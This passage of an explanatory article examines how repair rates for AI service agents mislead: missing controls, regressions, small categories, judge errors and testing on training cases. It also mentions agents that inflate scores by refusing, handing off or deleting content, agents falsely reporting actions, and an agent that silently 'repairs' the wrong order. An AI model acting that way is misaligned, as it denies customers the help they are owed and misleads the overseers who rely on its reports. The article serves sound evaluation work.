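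The study does not measure the effect of training. Nobody trained a model between the failure and the retest, and the paper doesn't report how often the original assistant would have succeeded on a second attempt. The study also includes no requests that had originally gone well, so it can't detect new failures.

The reward model predicts what users like and doesn't check replies against a source, so a fluent new error could count as a repair. The 54.8% rate for factual errors therefore doesn't show how many the assistants corrected. The model also compares pairs of replies, and the paper doesn't explain how the model judges a single reply to be satisfactory. In a test on 800 pairs, it picked the reply that the user had preferred 77% of the time, or 82% when it had a profile of the user, compared with 83% for human annotators. Its accuracy was lowest on pairs that differed in style (62% without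 a profile and 76% with one), so the low repair rates for verbosity and formatting may partly result from the model's errors.

### Some failures disappear on their own

Suppose turns that failed once fail again 40% of the time. The unchanged model then "repairs" 60% of them. If a trained model handles 75%, training has cut failures from 40% to 25%:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{1 - R_{\text{trained}}}{1 - R_{\text{unchanged}}} = 1 - \frac{0.25}{0.40} = 37.5\%$$

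A company that advertised "75% repaired" would be claiming twice the real improvement.

Some failures recur much more often than others when the same turn is replayed. One of Giga's logged turns leaked reasoning in 26 of 40 replays, so it would appear repaired in 35% of retests even if the model had not changed. An error that occurs in one attempt out of 20 would appear repaired in 95% of retests.

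Without a control like Giga's replay of the original model, a comparison between categories can point the wrong way. In this invented example, the category with the lower repair rate improved more:

| Category | Unchanged model: repaired (%) | Trained model: repaired (%) | Cut in failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread return deadline | 10 | 40 | 33 |
| Invented delivery detail | 80 | 85 | 25 |

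The agent misreads the deadline almost every time, perhaps because the policy is confusing. It only occasionally gets delivery details wrong, and those errors mostly go away by themselves.

### What the change broke

Retesting only old failures also misses regressions, cases that were right before the change and wrong after it. If 300 of 10,000 turns contain an error, repairing 80% of the errors leaves 60. If the change also breaks 1% of the other 9,700 turns, it adds 97 errors, for a total of 157. The repair rate is 80%, but errors have fallen by only 48%. If the change broke 2.5% of the correct turns, the whole gain would disappear.

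Chance affects correct turns too. If the unchanged model "repairs" 60% of its 300 errors on a rerun and still makes 300 in total, it must have made 180 new errors, on about 1.9% of the turns it had got right. Some new errors are therefore normal, and the unchanged model must be the control for both old failures and old successes.

Researchers who study software updates call such a regression a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use this rate:

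$$\text{NFR} = P(\text{new answer wrong} \mid \text{old answer right})$$

In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, Qwen2.5 named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". On a coding test, five newer models failed between 10 and 17 of the problems that their predecessors had solved. The predecessors had solved between 43 and 125, so each update broke at least 8% of the old successes. These were full model releases, which change a model far more than training on a few thousand preference pairs would. Sheng and Lu also generated only one answer per model, and they cite Cacioli (2026), who considers repeated sampling more reliable.

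*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of optimization problems, shows how much the second number matters. The team had language models turn planning problems into equations and code. Of 801 outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, 442 gave a wrong result and 359 a right one. The team then compared its repair system, OPT-Kraken, with three simpler methods.

| Repair method | Wrong outputs repaired (%) | Right outputs broken (%) | Right outputs afterwards (%) |
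|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.8 |
| One simple prompt | 21.3 | 0.3 | 56.4 |
| One prompt with step-by-step checks | 25.6 | 2.8 | 57.7 |
| Separate diagnosis, repair and review | 26.7 | 8.4 | 55.8 |
| OPT-Kraken | 36.9 | 0.6 | 64.9 |

The method with separate stages repaired more errors than the simple prompt but ended with fewer correct outputs. When GPT-5.6 Sol revised its own work with the simple prompt, it repaired 7.9% of the wrong outputs but made 6.6% of the correct ones wrong, so its accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 51.7%.

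OPT-Kraken's 0.6% does not predict the effect of retraining a service agent, because OPT-Kraken edits a finished output and keeps the original whenever an edit fails its checks. Retraining changes the model behind every future reply, including replies that nobody meant to change, and leaves no original to fall back on. Planning problems also have known numerical answers, although faulty equations can still produce the right one. Wu and colleagues checked by hand and found that this had happened in 4 of the 359 right results. In one case, the equations left out a requirement for at least five large boxes, but the answer was still right because the best solution used six.

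A small lead in repair rate can also be largely offset by regressions, which are right answers that become wrong. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, compares two ways of choosing which questions to pass to a second memory tier. One repaired 181 of 267 wrong answers (67.8%) and broke 33 of 273 right ones, a net gain of 148. The other repaired 170 of 262 (64.9%) and broke 26 of 339, a net gain of 144.

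It can be hard to tell whether a change to a good reply did any damage. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested repairs on answers that models had written from retrieved documents, which is close to a support agent's task. The detector flagged 916 answers, including 176 that human annotators had marked as clean. The system edited 83.5% of those 176. The results don't show whether the edits spoiled good answers or removed errors that the annotators had missed. Like OPT-Kraken, this system edits finished text, so it doesn't show how retraining would affect clean replies. A team retraining an agent would have to judge the changed replies against the evidence, because counting changes alone overstates the damage.

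### Failures that move

A change can remove errors from one category and add them to another. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate phone apps and websites, grouping screens by what the user does there and counting the failures in each group. On average, 20% of the groups contained 60.4% of the failures. In three apps, the least visited quarter of the groups accounted for only about 4% of all steps, so an agent could fail there constantly with little effect on its overall success rate.

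They also compared two versions of one agent, UI-TARS-7B, trained with SFT and with DPO. In a maps app, the two versions shared one of their worst screen groups, but each also had one of its own. For the SFT version it was the route map, where it mostly failed by misjudging what the map showed or tapping the wrong target. For the DPO version it was the search screen for the starting point, where it mostly failed by typing the wrong location. Retesting only the SFT version's route-map failures would have missed the DPO version's failures on the search screen.

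In the other two apps, both versions had the same worst screens. Zhang and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from a single pair of models. Their agents click and type rather than make claims to customers, and the DPO training did not target a particular kind of error.

Service agents show similar shifts. T-Tech's GRPO agent made far fewer claims from outside its evidence than the SFT agent, but it distorted that evidence slightly more often per request. DIMF's first round of DPO lowered success for three of five services. A team that trains an agent to stop inventing refund times should therefore also check what it says about eligibility, fees and delivery, even if those categories had few failures before training.

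### Small categories and changing mixes

Splitting failures into categories leaves few cases in each. If a new model repairs 9 of 10 failures in one category and 70 of 100 in another, the 95% Wilson intervals are about 60–98% and 60–78%. These overlap too much to show which category has the higher true repair rate. UXBench Pro has only about 68 factual errors, so a single assistant that repaired 54.8% of them would have an interval of roughly 43–66%.

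With many small categories, some will have unusually high or low repair rates by luck. Suppose a report has ten categories of ten failures each, and the true repair rate is 70% in all of them. There is about an 80% chance that at least one category shows 9 or 10 repairs, and about the same chance that at least one shows 5 or fewer. A vendor could advertise the high rate, and an engineer could waste a month investigating the low one, even though the true rates are the same.

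Averages across categories depend on the mix:

$$R = \sum_k w_k R_k$$

Here *w*_k is category *k*'s share of the retested failures. In the study of document-based answers, deleting unsupported claims lowered the share of answers judged to contain hallucinations by 48.0 percentage points for summaries and 48.5 for question answering, but by only 33.9 for descriptions written from structured data. Those descriptions made up 63% of the sample, so the overall reduction was 39.2 points. With equal numbers of each task, it would have been about 43.5. A company can likewise raise its overall repair rate by retesting more of the failures that are easy to repair.

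### Which category, and how serious?

One reply can have several faults. Suppose the tool refuses a customer's refund, but the agent replies, "Your refund is approved and should arrive on Friday." This reply contradicts the evidence and invents a date. If the new agent drops the date but still announces the refund, the invention counts as repaired under one method but not under a stricter one, which requires the whole reply to be acceptable. The stricter method is better for customers. A report should also give the number of distinct conversations, since a failure with two labels appears in two rows.

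Category labels can also be wrong. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a system that diagnoses and repairs failed answers in document search, used a small model to sort 3,131 failures into four types. The model's labels matched a larger model's on 94.9% of the format errors but only 62.0% of the search errors, which it often confused with retrieval errors. When two categories are confused, some failures count toward the wrong category's repair rate. The system repaired 22.1% of the failures it diagnosed correctly and 10.5% of the others. Misdiagnosis may not explain the whole gap, because failures that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair.

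A repair rate gives every failure the same weight. If an agent gives 90 customers the wrong opening hours and promises 10 others a refund they can't get, fixing all of the first kind and none of the second gives a repair rate of 90%. A report should separately count failures that lose customers money or a booking.

### When the judge accepts a bad repair

A judge's mistakes can affect the repair rate twice. If the judge wrongly flagged some good replies as failures, most of them will pass a retest even if the agent has not improved. The judge may also pass bad replies in the retest. Suppose it passes 95% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. An agent that repairs 60% of its failures will appear to repair 65%, and one that repairs none will appear to repair 20%.

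The measured size of an effect can vary greatly with the model used as judge. When Mulakkayala and colleagues rewrote unsupported claims instead of deleting them, the share of answers judged to contain hallucinations fell by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma, which flagged nearly every answer both before and after. The same repair method removed the most hallucinations under all three judges, so that result is more believable than any single judge's figure.

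Deletion scored best, but it kept only 64.3% of the text on average. One answer included the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year sentence but not the arrest date, and deletion removed both. A service agent can likewise inflate its repair rate by saying less.

Refusals and handoffs can also inflate repair rates. Meituan's DPO model, which sent customers to a human in its first turn, would score very well on old failures if any handoff counted as a repair. A handoff is right when the agent lacks the evidence or the authority to help, but "I don't have a time for that" is a new failure when the answer is in the agent's documents. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the same principle to questions about images, counting correct answers lost when a model is taught to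 abstain as regressions.

The definition of "acceptable" can even reverse a comparison. *SecondChance* (2026) tested how agents recover from errors with different amounts of help. GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely in 20 runs without help and in 32 when told where the error was. If a recovery counts only when the agent tells the user about the error and gets agreement before fixing it, those numbers drop to 9 without help and 2 with it. The number of rejected runs also rose from 122 to 151 under a rule that ignored handovers to a human and looked for an admission of the error only in the agent's last message. A company should therefore settle its definition before the retest, particularly for refunds and cancellations, where an agent that "repairs" the wrong order without telling the user can do more harm.

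### Testing on the training cases

If a team trains a model on its logged failures and then retests it on the same ones, the model may have memorised the corrected replies, and its repair rate would be weak evidence of how it performs with new customers. Zhang and colleagues measured a related effect with written hints for screens where agents often failed. The hints raised success by 2.8 points when they were tested on the same recordings used to find those screens, and by 1.9 points on recordings kept apart, although for a slightly different set of agents. Those hints did not change the models. Training on a few hundred corrected replies could leave a wider gap, because the model can learn the replies themselves.

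Turns from one conversation should all go into either the training set or the test set, as in Giga's experiment. Near-copies of the same complaint should also be kept together. Testing on failures from a later week is harder and more realistic.

### A sound report

The table below gives invented figures for two categories of hallucination. Both models answered the same requests, and none of the test conversations appeared in training. The new-error row covers turns that were correct in the logs, and the fresh sample is a random selection that people labelled. The first category has the higher repair rate after training (75% against 60%), but the second has the larger cut in failures. In the second category, the judge caught 90% of the unchanged model's bad replies but only 71% of the trained model's, so some of the 24 repairs counted there may be failures it missed. The team should have people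 recheck them before publishing the rate.

| Measure | Invented refund times: unchanged model | Trained model | False reports of actions: unchanged model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old failures retested, out of all confirmed | 200 of 260 | 200 of 260 | 40 of 55 | 40 of 55 |
| Acceptable on retest | 120 (60%) | 150 (75%) | 10 (25%) | 24 (60%) |
| 95% interval | 53–67% | 69–80% | 14–40% | 45–74% |
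| Acceptable replies that were refusals or handoffs | 6 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Cut in failures compared with the unchanged model | – | 37.5% | – | 47% |
| Remaining failures that cost the customer money | 12 | 11 | 20 | 10 |
| New errors in 5,000 previously correct turns | 61 | 42 | 6 | 5 |
| Errors in a fresh sample of 5,000 turns | 100 (2.0%) | 66 (1.3%) | 25 (0.5%) | 15 (0.3%) |
| Bad replies that the judge caught, according to human labels | 86% | 84% | 90% | 71% |
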